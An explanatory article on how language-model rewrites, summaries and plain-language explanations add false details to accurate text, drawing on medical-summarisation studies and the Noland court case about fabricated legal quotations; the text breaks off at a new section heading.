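# How AI rewriting and explanation add falsehoods to accurate text

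## What elaboration is, and how it can make an accurate text false

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to written instructions. People often give it an existing text, such as an email, a medical leaflet or a paragraph of research, and ask for a cleaner, shorter or plainer version. The text they provide is the source text, and a rewrite is any output that should preserve its content, whether a corrected copy, a summary or a long explanation. Rewrites often contain elaboration, which is material that the source text lacks, such as a definition, an example, a background fact or a comparison. Much of it is true, and readers are glad of it. Some is untrue or gives readers a wrong idea of what the source text contained. Such elaboration is a false addition, and it makes the rewrite partly false even when the source text is accurate.

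### What users ask for

A user who writes "fix the grammar" wants better spelling and punctuation without any change to the claims, meaning the individual statements that are true or false on their own. Paraphrasing and polishing change more of the words, and summarising leaves things out, but none of these tasks calls for new content. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists both rewriting and summarising among the requests that users sent to OpenAI's models. It classes summarising as a "closed-domain" task, meaning one whose output should contain no information that the input lacks.

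It is harder to tell whether "simplify this" is a request for elaboration. Shorter words and sentences may be enough, but a reader who doesn't know the word "artery" needs to learn what one is. Some researchers study this kind of addition as a separate task called elaborative simplification. *Elaborative Simplification* (Srikanth and Li, 2020) describes a news story about Egyptian mummies. The version for young readers adds one sentence defining an artery and another explaining that the artery could show whether the person had been healthy. The definition would fit any text about arteries, but the sentence about health interprets this particular story.

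The requests "explain this", "add some context" and "expand this into a page" call for the most elaboration, because no one can fulfill them without adding material. A model that only restated the source text in shorter words would fail.

The instruction determines whether an elaboration is wanted but doesn't affect whether it is true. A sentence defining "artery" is an unrequested addition if the user asked only for grammar fixes, and part of the task if the user asked to have the text explained to a ten-year-old, but the definition is equally true in both cases.

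### How a model produces a rewrite

A language model usually writes the whole rewrite afresh, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, rather than editing the source text in place. From the instruction, the source text and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, and the computation runs again with that token added. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) writes the probability of a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ as the product $\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting it to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next. No step in this procedure checks the new sentence against the source text, so the process that copies "120 adults" can also add a detail that trial reports tend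 to contain. A model with only this training continues text and does not reliably answer requests, so developers next train it on examples of requests with good replies. Preference training then pushes the model towards outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate higher. In the version used by Ouyang and colleagues, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human labellers ranked several outputs for the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give higher scores to outputs the labellers would prefer. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, then adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored higher. Some developers do without a separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of better and worse outputs, a method called direct preference optimisation.

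### Faithfulness and factuality

A claim in a rewrite is faithful if the source text supports it and factual if it is true of the world, so it can be either one without the other.

A source can support a claim that it states in different words or only implies. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a claim as supported if an ordinary listener would agree to it with the words "According to the source" in front. One of their sources gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. A rewrite may therefore state that he was 25 when the album came out, although the number 25 doesn't appear in the source. This test doesn't check whether the source is right, which Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave to other checks.

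Crossing the two tests gives four cases.

| | True of the world | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The source text supports the claim** | *Supported and true.* The source text dates US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and so does the rewrite. | *Supported by a mistaken source, but false.* The source text places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town, which has never hosted them, and the rewrite repeats this. |
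| **The source text does not support the claim** | *Unsupported but true.* The source text mentions only "Mr Juncker"; the rewrite has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". | *Unsupported and false.* The source text is about the politician Zac Goldsmith; the rewrite names a "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. |

The Cape Town case comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which also uses it to make the opposite point. If a user asks where the Games took place according to that document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is correct about the world but unfaithful to the document.

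In the strict sense, a source text supports a rewrite only if it entails the rewrite, meaning that if the source is true, the rewrite must be too. So a fully faithful rewrite of an accurate text has to be true. But a true rewrite isn't necessarily faithful, because it can contain a good deal that the source text lacks.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two tests out as rules. They deal with answers to questions, which they compare with a short reference answer $R$, but the logic carries over to a rewrite and its source text. Each rule gives the value 1 when the answer is at fault:

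$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \;\text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \;\text{ if some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

Here $R \not\models c$ means that the reference gives too little evidence for $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts $c$. A claim can lack evidence without being contradicted, and elaboration often adds claims of this kind. A single false detail, such as a wrong date, makes an otherwise correct answer fail both rules. A detail that is true but unsupported by the reference makes it fail only the faithfulness rule. The factuality rule also assumes that the reference is right, so "Paris" would fail it if the reference were the Cape Town document.

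### Why unsupported text came to count as hallucination

Researchers usually call unsupported output hallucination, but they don't all define the term the same way. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

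*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applies a strict rule to summaries, under which any passage that the source document doesn't support is a hallucination. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document are exempt. An intrinsic hallucination combines the document's own material wrongly. In the paper's example, an article on the 2016 London mayoral race mentions Sadiq Khan and the office of mayor, and one summary combined these into "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, such as the year 2016, which the article never gives. Because the year is correct, Maynez and colleagues call it a factual hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) later defined the terms slightly differently, using "intrinsic"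 for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In newer work, Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data.

There were decent reasons for counting even a correct year as an error. A summary is a shorter version of a document, so the document is the natural standard for judging it. Ji and colleagues add that nobody can verify extra material from the source, which makes it a risk in a summary of a patient's records even if it is true. The rule is also easy to apply, since a checker needs only the two texts and no knowledge of the subject. And it guards against a fault in training data. In the articles that Maynez and colleagues used, a journalist's opening sentence served as the example summary, and journalists often put facts in the opening that appear nowhere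 else in the piece. A system that learns from such pairs can learn to add facts that aren't in the source.

But the rule never had universal support. Maynez and colleagues themselves favoured additions that are true and improve the summary, because human summarisers also draw on background knowledge. They point out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021), the source of the Juncker example, argues that Juncker's title helps a reader who does not know who he is.

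One can defend the strict rule as the cautious choice in summarisation, but it stops making sense when the task is to explain. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) deals with plain-language summaries, which are short versions of medical research for people without medical training. Such a summary may need to explain what a bronchodilator is when the scientific abstract never mentions one. Under the strict rule, that explanation is a hallucination, as is every other definition, background fact and example, so the safest summary would explain nothing. *PlainQAFact* therefore separates sentences that simplify the source from sentences that elaborate on it, and checks the elaborations against outside medical references as well as the abstract. This division is sensible, but it means the checker needs more than the source and the summary. *PlainQAFact* is one of several reference-free checks, which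 don't rely on a model answer by a human writer.

### One sentence, six rewrites

A made-up sentence shows how differently an accurate text can go wrong:

> In a trial of 120 adults, drug A may have lowered blood pressure slightly more than placebo.

Suppose that the sentence is accurate, and that the trial lasted eight weeks, which the sentence leaves out.

1. *A true definition added.* "In a trial of 120 adults, drug A may have lowered blood pressure slightly more than placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient." Nothing became false. The definition fails the strict faithfulness test and helps anyone who did not know the word.

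2. *A wrong explanation.* "In a trial of 120 adults, drug A may have lowered blood pressure slightly more than placebo, the treatment patients normally receive." The definition of placebo is false, and the damage spreads to the finding. A reader will now believe that drug A may have done slightly better than existing medicine, a comparison the trial never made. Yet every word of the source sentence is still there.

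3. *An invented detail.* "In a 12-week trial of 120 adults, drug A may have lowered blood pressure slightly more than placebo." The duration is false, since the trial lasted eight weeks. Had it lasted twelve, the detail would have been true by luck, and a reader would still be wrong to think that the source text gave it.

4. *Inflated certainty.* "In a trial of 120 adults, drug A lowered blood pressure slightly more than placebo." Two words have gone and none has arrived. What became false is the strength of the evidence: the trial left the effect in doubt, and the rewrite presents it as settled. Drug A may in fact work, but that would not repair the sentence as an account of this trial. Liu and colleagues make the general point that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and that a checker should not merge them.

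5. *Changed framing.* "In an encouraging result, drug A may have lowered blood pressure more than placebo, if only slightly, in a trial of 120 adults." The number of people, the "may", the comparison and the small size of the effect all survive. "Encouraging" is an opinion, and the false part is whose opinion it appears to be, because the source sentence contains no verdict on the result. The size of the effect has also slipped into an aside. With "disappointing" in the same place, the same facts would lean the other way.

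6. *A misleading analogy.* "Drug A may have lowered blood pressure slightly more than placebo in a trial of 120 adults, much as opening a valve lets the pressure out of a boiler." The statement about boilers is true. What a reader carries over from it is false, or at least has no basis: a large and sudden drop, where the source sentence has a slight difference between two groups, and a mechanism, where it has none.

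The labels intrinsic and extrinsic fit some of these better than others. Both definitions of placebo are extrinsic, as is the 12-week duration, so the label groups a helpful sentence with two harmful ones. The missing "may have" is harder to classify. "May have lowered" does not entail "lowered", but dropping the hedge adds no new fact and does not flatly contradict the source. In *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026) found shifts of this kind often enough that they added a third category, paraphrase error, for rewording that alters the meaning. In their example, a news report suggests that Pakistan may lose preferential treatment from the United States, and the summary has a warning that the treatment might be revoked, which is much more threatening even though the facts are nearly identical.

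## Explanations and definitions that turn out wrong

When a reader asks for an explanation, new material is welcome as long as it is true. In You and Guo's study of plain-language medical summaries, annotators classed 44% of the sentences as explanation and the rest as simplified source text. People who ask for explanations usually lack the knowledge to spot mistakes in them.

### What writers add when they explain

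The explanations that human editors add to news stories for children help show what explanation involves. Srikanth and Li collected such additions from Newsela, a set of English news articles that professional editors had rewritten for school pupils. They took the version for the youngest readers, used software to find sentences with no counterpart in the original, and asked people to confirm that those sentences contained something new. This gave 1,299 elaborations from 1,042 articles.

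Some of the added explanations, like the definition of an artery, would fit almost any article, while others fit only one story. For example, an editor added a sentence to a piece about jobs in New Haven explaining that many young people there can't afford the training they need. Annotators rated how closely each elaboration depended on its story. They rated 406 low, 423 medium and 470 high, so roughly a third of what the editors added could have come from a dictionary.

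In *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023) treated each of the same 1,299 elaborations as the answer to a question that a reader would ask at that point. The New Haven sentence, for example, answers "Why don't people acquire the necessary skills?" Annotators wrote 2,878 questions, and an automatic classifier sorted them by type. About 34% were about what something is, 16% about examples, 14% about consequences, 12% about causes and 8% about how something is done.

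Some of these types are easier to get wrong than others. A definition draws on general knowledge that anyone can look up, while a cause or consequence often depends on facts about one event. In a story about the tightrope walker Wallenda, an editor answered the question "What if he falls?" with "There are no nets to catch him if he falls." Without information about the nets, a model would have to guess, and the guess would read just as smoothly. Neither paper checked whether the editors' additions were true, only whether they were new, so the collection can't show how often human editors make errors. It does suggest that a specific question helps, since GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote better elaborations when Wu and colleagues gave it the reader's question than when they gave it a generic prompt or none.

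### FactPICO and the models of 2023

In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) did check whether the additions were true. They took 115 abstracts of randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, and had three models write a plain-language summary of each, for a total of 345. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2-Chat and Stanford University's small model Alpaca. The prompts contained no sample summaries, because an ordinary user wouldn't supply any. They also left out every abstract that already had a human-written plain-language version in PubMed, the main database of medical research, in case a model had seen that version in training.

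Two fifth-year medical students rated from 1 to 4 how accurately each summary conveyed the trial's population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO), along with its findings. They also marked every passage of added information, judged whether it was correct, and recorded their reasons.

Both students read 75 of the summaries, so their agreement could be measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on whether a sentence contained added information (0.65) than on whether the addition was correct (0.86, based on the 48 passages both had marked as additions). They agreed least on the trial's findings (0.47).

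| | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with at least one false addition | 7.0% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| False additions in total | 8 | 53 | 57 |
| Average accuracy rating (1 to 4) | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Overlap in wording with the abstract (0 to 1) | 0.479 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Drop in reading level, in US school grades | −0.61 | 2.87 | 2.92 |

The paper's text describes the 31.3% for GPT-4 as a share of all additions, but the caption of the results table defines it as a share of summaries, which matches the arithmetic (36 of 115 summaries). The table doesn't give the number of correct additions, so readers can't use it to work out how likely any single explanation was to be wrong. The count of false additions includes passages that only one of the students marked, so it is slightly higher than it would be if it included only passages they all marked.

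Many of the additions were good. One abstract was about neck pain in "chronic whiplash syndrome", and GPT-4 explained whiplash as "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard". Another abstract mentioned the removal of third molars, which Llama-2 called wisdom teeth. The students marked both as correct additions.

The false explanations rarely misdefined a word. One abstract describes a study of whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 wrote: "Raloxifene is a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones." This reads like a definition, which readers expect near the start of a plain-language text and don't think to question. But it states the study's hypothesis as known fact and leaves out the rats. Joseph and colleagues label this error "jumping to conclusions". It overlaps with raised certainty, though here the model put the unproved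 claim in the background information rather than in the findings.

GPT-4's summary of a knee osteoarthritis trial went wrong in a less obvious way. The trial found that morphine and triamcinolone, a steroid, relieved pain equally well when injected into the joint, and its abstract suggested that morphine was possibly the better option because it had fewer side effects. GPT-4 reported this correctly, but added that if "granny or grandpa" has pain from osteoarthritis, "an injection with morphine could help them better". The student who marked the passage called it neither factual nor good advice, "even though the information within is technically true". The verdict is defensible. Because the two drugs relieved pain equally, "help them better" is true only if it refers to side effects, and most readers won't take it that way. The added sentence also turns a comparison between two groups of patients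 into a recommendation for someone's grandparent, which nobody in the trial had made.

The accuracy ratings reveal errors that counting additions would miss. One trial compared general advice on healthy eating with several levels of personalised advice, one of which included a test for a gene linked to heart health. GPT-4's summary left out the general advice and compared people who had the gene with people who didn't. Its terms were easy to follow, but it reported the result of a comparison that the trial was not designed to make.

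### Copying as a way to avoid error

Alpaca had by far the fewest false additions, but it explained almost nothing, so it had few chances to explain something wrongly. It mostly deleted sentences from the abstracts and kept the rest, so its summaries overlapped heavily with the original wording. They were also slightly harder to read than the abstracts. GPT-4 and Llama-2 rephrased nearly everything and lowered the reading level by almost three school grades, and their summaries contained most of the false additions.

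Joseph and colleagues call this a clear trade-off between simplicity and factuality, but they tested only three models, one of which barely attempted the task, so the evidence for a general rule is weak. A competition at the Text Retrieval Conference provides a larger comparison of systems that rewrite medical abstracts sentence by sentence. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports expert scores from 0 to 100 for the 19 entries of 2024. The most accurate entry scored 97.7 for accuracy but only 48.8 for simplicity, which resembles Alpaca's result. Another scored 93.1 for accuracy and 92.3 for simplicity, and across abstracts the two scores were not strongly correlated. A system can therefore simplify a great deal and remain accurate, though copying is still the easiest way to get a high accuracy score.

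The same competition had a narrower task, in which systems supplied only a replacement or an explanation for a difficult term. Five entries reached expert scoring, and their accuracy ranged from 80.6 to 95.6. Systems evidently had some difficulty with single terms even when they didn't have to rewrite the sentence.

### Newer models

Models have since become somewhat better at restating a source text, but there is no good evidence that they have become better at explaining it. Later studies count different things from FactPICO, so their figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 31.3%. One of them does compare two generations of OpenAI models on the same task.

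Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, used five models to write plain-language versions of abstracts from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They then used GPT-5.2 to check claims that simplified the abstract against the abstract itself, and claims that explained something against five passages retrieved from PubMed. They compared its verdicts with those of three medical annotators. In GPT-5.2's own summaries, 98% of the simplified claims were supported, but only 64% of the explanations were. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 95% and 67%. The other three models, all smaller, showed the same gap.

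An explanation can be true even if this test finds no support for it. The five passages come from the research literature, which rarely defines basic terms such as "artery", so a correct everyday definition can easily fail. The share of explanations that are false is therefore probably well below the 36% implied by GPT-5.2's score. Comparing the two models is more informative because both were checked the same way, and the newer GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o on explanations. GPT-5.2 may have attempted more of them, since its summaries supplied 33% of the definitions, examples and background that readers had asked for, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

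Chan and colleagues asked five models for more explanation by giving them a profile of the individual reader, and the share of supported explanations fell for all five. With the profile, GPT-5.2's summaries supplied 55% of what readers had asked for, but its share of supported explanations fell from 64% to 51%.

*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when specialists judged text from their own knowledge. The study, at a hospital in Essen, tested letters that explain to cancer patients what an expert panel concluded from their genetic results. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, wrote 50 letters in German, and seven cancer specialists annotated them, two to each letter. They recorded whether an error concerned the patient's own record or general medical background, such as a wrongly defined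 biomarker. A correct explanation could therefore pass even if nothing in the source matched it.

The annotators found errors in 16% of paragraphs. With plain instructions, only 8 of the 68 content errors concerned medical background, including missing and irrelevant explanations as well as false ones. The other 60 concerned the patient's record. So the model explained medicine fairly well and had more trouble reporting the case, nearly the reverse of what Chan and colleagues found. Part of the difference must come from how errors were judged, since an oncologist recognises a correct definition that five research passages may not confirm. The documents also differ. A tumour board's record is about a thousand words of dense findings, and the annotators counted omissions from it as errors.

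Pakull and colleagues then added an expert-written example to the prompt, hoping to improve the style. Errors about medical background rose from 8 to 41. In some documents the model copied material from the example, and in the worst cases it recommended a drug that was not indicated for the patient. The number of documents with at least one critical error (one that could harm the patient) rose from 5 to 10 out of 25. The samples are small and the differences were not statistically significant, but the errors with copied drug names almost certainly came from the example.

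*PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea than either of those studies of what a wrong explanation looks like in a fluent modern summary. Two physicians corrected 2,000 summaries that GPT-4 had drafted for four kinds of reader, from laypeople to medical experts. The paper's list of error types has a group for faulty new information, with separate entries for wrong definitions, synonyms and background. Calling anti-inflammatory drugs "painkillers" is a wrong synonym, and describing a rare disorder as common is wrong background. The paper gives no rates for these errors, but the summaries for laypeople had more room for them. The finished versions averaged 271 words, against 166 for experts, and the extra length included definitions and context.

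Such errors are easy to miss. Salvi and colleagues praise one of their paper's sample summaries for preserving the original meaning, though it gets a definition wrong. The source abstract describes pregabalin as an antiepileptic drug widely used for seizures and for some kinds of chronic pain, including fibromyalgia. GPT-4o's version for laypeople opens by defining antiepileptic drugs in general as "medicines used to treat seizures and chronic pain like fibromyalgia", which applies a use of pregabalin to the whole class. Some other antiepileptics do treat some kinds of pain, so the definition isn't absurd, but a person taking one for epilepsy would get the wrong idea of what it is for.

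### How the definition of an error changes the count

Radiology has produced more studies of this kind than any other field, because patients often see their scan reports before a doctor explains them. A meta-analysis, *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, covers 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports, and 35 of the studies used OpenAI's models. Its main outcomes are readability and ratings from laypeople and clinicians. A simplified report can score well on both and still contain a false explanation.

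Studies that did look for errors disagree, largely because they looked for different ones. *Enhancing Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) Report Comprehension in Spinal Trauma* found no hallucinations in ChatGPT's explanations of spinal scans, but it defined a hallucination as wholly fabricated content that is both incorrect and unrelated to the original report. Under that definition, a wrong explanation of a fracture named in the report wouldn't count. The result is evidence against the invention of unrelated content, but it is much less relevant to the errors in FactPICO, nearly all of which stemmed from something in the abstract.

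The error rate is higher under a broader standard. In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, two radiologists judged 85% of an OpenAI model's explanations of radiology findings, written at the level of a ten-year-old, to be accurate. The other 15% fell short in some way, but how much this matters depends on the mistake. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* sensibly separates serious mistakes from minor ones. Its two radiologists counted a wrong explanation as a critical error if it pointed to a different disease or made the patient's condition seem worse. They counted a mistake as a formal inaccuracy if it would change neither the interpretation nor the treatment.

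### Comparison with human writers

A model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human one for comparison, which few studies provide. Ondov and colleagues made this comparison in the 2023 round of their competition, where experts scored four sets of human-written versions alongside those from six systems. Members of the research team wrote three of the human sets, and professional science writers wrote the fourth. For the accuracy of replaced and explained terms, the human sets averaged 95.8 out of 100, ranging from 92.9 to 98.7. The best system, a language model that the organisers prompted themselves, scored 96.9, and the other five scored between 89.6 and 93.9.

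The judges marked each sentence −1, 0 or 1, and the organisers rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 100, so the scores are not percentages of correct explanations. A score of 95.8 could mean that about one sentence in 24 was plainly wrong, or that about one in 12 was partly wrong. Professional writers and people who know the field also explain terms badly now and then, and the best system of 2023 scored within their range. The sample was 40 abstracts, so the ranking of the top few is not very reliable.

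In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) ran a blinded comparison on 18 reviews. Assessors thought 64% of GPT-4o's summaries were good enough to submit, against 36% of the published human ones. They rated information, readability and level of detail, and followed a checklist based on Cochrane's guidance, but did not count false statements. Several early versions of the prompt led GPT-4o to hallucinate, omit content or change the meaning, and the team revised the wording until these problems stopped, which is more work than most users would put in. The trial therefore shows that readers can rate a carefully prompted GPT-4o's summaries as highly as ordinary human ones, but not that the summaries are as accurate.

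Readers' approval of an explanation is a poor guide to how well they understood it. Chan and colleagues had 50 people without medical training read three human-written Cochrane summaries and then three that GPT-5.2 had tailored to their questions. The readers rated the tailored summaries higher on every quality, including faithfulness to the abstract, which they had no good way to judge. Average comprehension was also higher, at 9.83 against 9.03, but the ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientists reading outside their own field also generally preferred GPT-4o-mini's simplifications to the expert-written originals, although they noticed some loss of technical precision.

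In Chan and colleagues' study, 13 of the 50 readers understood less with the tailored summaries than with the human-written ones. Eight of them scored one point lower, which may be chance. Among the other five, the researchers traced some of the losses to conversations in which the chatbot speculated beyond the evidence or drew attention away from the main findings.

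## Invented details, quotations and citations

Some kinds of text have standard parts. A doctor's case report opens with the patient's age and sex, a legal brief cites and often quotes earlier court decisions, and a reference to a journal article lists authors, a title, a year and page numbers. A language model learns these patterns in training and may invent a part that the source text lacks. If the source doesn't give a patient's age, the model is more likely to write something like "A 54-year-old woman" than "A patient of unknown age", because case reports far more often begin that way.

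An invented detail is harder to check than a wrong definition because a reader can't look it up in a textbook and has to go back to the patient, the court decision or the article. Readers also have less reason to doubt it. They can tell that a definition is there to help them, but an age in a rewritten patient history looks like something the patient reported.

### Patient histories in clinical style

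Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) measured this kind of invention in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, a study of whether models diagnose patients less accurately when the patients describe an illness in their own words. They took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All 1,000 begin with the patient's age in the same form ("A 53-year-old man"), which the researchers used to search for suitable cases.

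Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retold each case in three ways: in clinical language, in the voice of a patient under financial strain, and in the voice of a patient who talks about family, tradition and the body in metaphors. Twelve small to medium-sized open models (3 to 24 billion parameters), two of them with extra medical training, then answered the exam question from each version. All twelve did worse on the patient-voice versions, by 9.6 percentage points on average. In one case, a shopkeeper with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, says he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of eleven models chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations.

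The most successful remedy was to have each model first rewrite the patient's account as a standard clinical case history, then answer from that history without seeing the original. The prompt required the model to keep every symptom and number, to leave out money worries and emotions, and not to "add, infer or interpret anything that is not in the narrative". If the patient gave only an approximate age, the model had to keep it approximate.

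The models invented details anyway. Among rewrites of the patient-voice narratives, 34% stated a numeric age that the narrative did not give. About half of these narratives had no age in figures, but some of those gave it in words or hinted at it, as when the shopkeeper mentions being "fifty-three years of age". Singh and colleagues don't explain whether their software would count a change from "fifty-three" to "53" as an invention. Such conversions can't account for most of the 34%, though, because the median error was 8 years. If the 34% is a share of all patient-voice rewrites, as the wording suggests, the models added a number in about 70% of rewrites where the narrative had no age in figures.

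The models also invented measurements. A vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the narrative appeared in 29% of rewrites in the financial-strain voice and 19% in the other patient voice. The models also often added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies". These may be more dangerous than a wrong age, since a patient who didn't mention an allergy may well have one, and a doctor who reads that there are none has no reason to ask. The share of patient-voice rewrites containing inventions ranged from 5% for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Mistral's Ministral 8B. All the models had the same instructions, so this kind of rewrite doesn't have to contain many inventions.

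Only about 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question, which the models weren't given during the rewrite. Singh and colleagues conclude that models occasionally recall the textbook case. This is plausible because the questions are public and may have been in the training data, but a normal temperature or pulse could also match by chance.

To test whether the additions did harm, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compare a sample of rewrites with their narratives. It counted an average of 3.1 clinically relevant additions per rewrite for the financial-strain voice, 2.5 for the other patient voice and 0.7 for the clinical one. Each addition was associated with a drop of 1.0 percentage point in the probability of a correct answer, after the researchers controlled for the question, the model and the share of the narrative's facts that the rewrite kept. At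 that rate, the additions in a typical patient-voice rewrite would lower the probability by two or three points. No clinician checked Gemini's counts, and the statistical controls can't rule out every other explanation for the drop.

Rewriting still helped on balance, raising overall accuracy in 10 of the 12 models, six of them by a statistically significant margin. The exceptions were Ministral 8B, which invented the most details, and OpenBioLLM, a medical model that mostly failed to give usable answers in this format. Across the eleven models other than OpenBioLLM, accuracy on the patient-voice narratives rose by 3.9 points. Less than half of this gain came from the set-up, because the second step used the exam's wording of the question rather than the patient's.

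Rewriting didn't help when the source text was already in clinical language. The models had little to translate, yet 8% of these rewrites contained an invented measurement, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average. The drop is small, but these rewrites are the experiment's closest match to the ordinary case of someone asking a model to rewrite a text that was already fine.

Singh and colleagues also tried replacing the prose with a form that had separate fields for age, symptoms, medicines and so on. The prompt told the model to enter "null" for any missing value. The main potential advantage is that models might invent fewer details, because leaving a field blank is more natural than omitting the age from a case history. The researchers didn't report how often the models invented entries for the form, so this advantage remains untested. But the form lost more of the patient's facts than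 the prose did, and the models were 7.1 points less accurate when they answered from it. The researchers recommend that a clinical system tell the model to state only values found in the source and keep the patient's own account visible to the doctor.

The patient narratives also contain invented details, since a model wrote them. An automatic check confirmed that each retelling preserved every fact from the exam case, and three physicians who read 300 of them found no missing or altered fact. Neither check was designed to catch additions. When three Gemini models listed the additions, they found at least one that was clinically relevant in 79% to 94% of the patient-voice retellings, depending on the voice and which model did the counting. Some additions were to be expected, because the prompts asked for a patient with a life outside the clinic. But the shopkeeper also reports that he has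 no back pain, chest pressure or trouble breathing, none of which the original case mentions. Even in the clinical retellings, which were supposed to stay close to the original length, the three models found relevant additions in 23%, 38% and 61% of cases. This wide spread suggests that such counts depend heavily on which model does the counting.

### The invented quotations in *Noland*

Courts have documented cases in which lawyers used AI to improve their briefs and ended up with invented quotations. The best-known is *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), from the California Court of Appeal. Sylvia Noland had sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over pay and commissions for her work as a leasing agent. The trial court decided the case for the owners without a trial (summary judgment), and her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed.

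His opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, and the court found that 21 were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more. Most of the cited cases exist but don't contain the quoted words, and many deal with other subjects. A few appear not to exist.

One of the quotations fitted Noland's argument suspiciously well. The owners had asked for summary judgment twice, and a judge had refused the first request because it was late, without considering its merits. Noland argued in her brief that the second request was improper. She quoted *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real 2011 decision, as holding that a party can't repeat such a request on the same issues without new facts or law, even if the first refusal was procedural. But *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment, and the judges knew of no other case that contained the quoted words. *Le Francois v. Goel*, a real decision of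 the California Supreme Court, went against her because it allows a trial court to reconsider its own earlier rulings.

The only evidence of what Mostafavi asked the AI to do is his own account. At oral argument, he said that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and run the results through other AI tools to check for errors. He admitted that he hadn't read the enhanced briefs before filing them. He later said, in the Daily Journal's *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI 'hallucinations'* (2025), that he had asked ChatGPT "to enhance the writing, the wording, to make it look more professionally written", and had then looked at "the format, not the content". LAist's *LA attorney issued historic fine over ChatGPT fabrications* reports that he told the news site CalMatters he hadn't known ChatGPT would add case citations.

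The court found that AI tools had created the false authorities and that Mostafavi had not read the cases he cited. It made no finding about what his drafts contained before he gave them to ChatGPT, or about the wording of his request. It believed him when he said he hadn't known AI could fabricate authorities and hadn't meant to deceive anyone, but it didn't accept this as an excuse. It ordered him to pay $10,000 to the court, give his client a copy of the opinion and have another sent to the State Bar.

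That gap matters if *Noland* is used as evidence about rewriting. By Mostafavi's account, asking for more professional wording produced a brief full of false quotations, and a model trained on many briefs might well add quotations when asked for professional writing. But he also told the court in writing that he relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which sounds like more than polishing, and the opinion refers to the AI tools he used to draft the briefs. Without the drafts and the chat records, nobody can tell how many of the 21 quotations came from a plain request for better wording.

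The case shows how easily such quotations can go unnoticed. Mostafavi evidently didn't correct them after using the other AI tools. The opposing lawyer had good reason to look for mistakes, but he told the Daily Journal that he had been too busy to check the citations and learned of the problem from the court. The judges found it by looking up the cases.

### Other lawyers who asked for better writing

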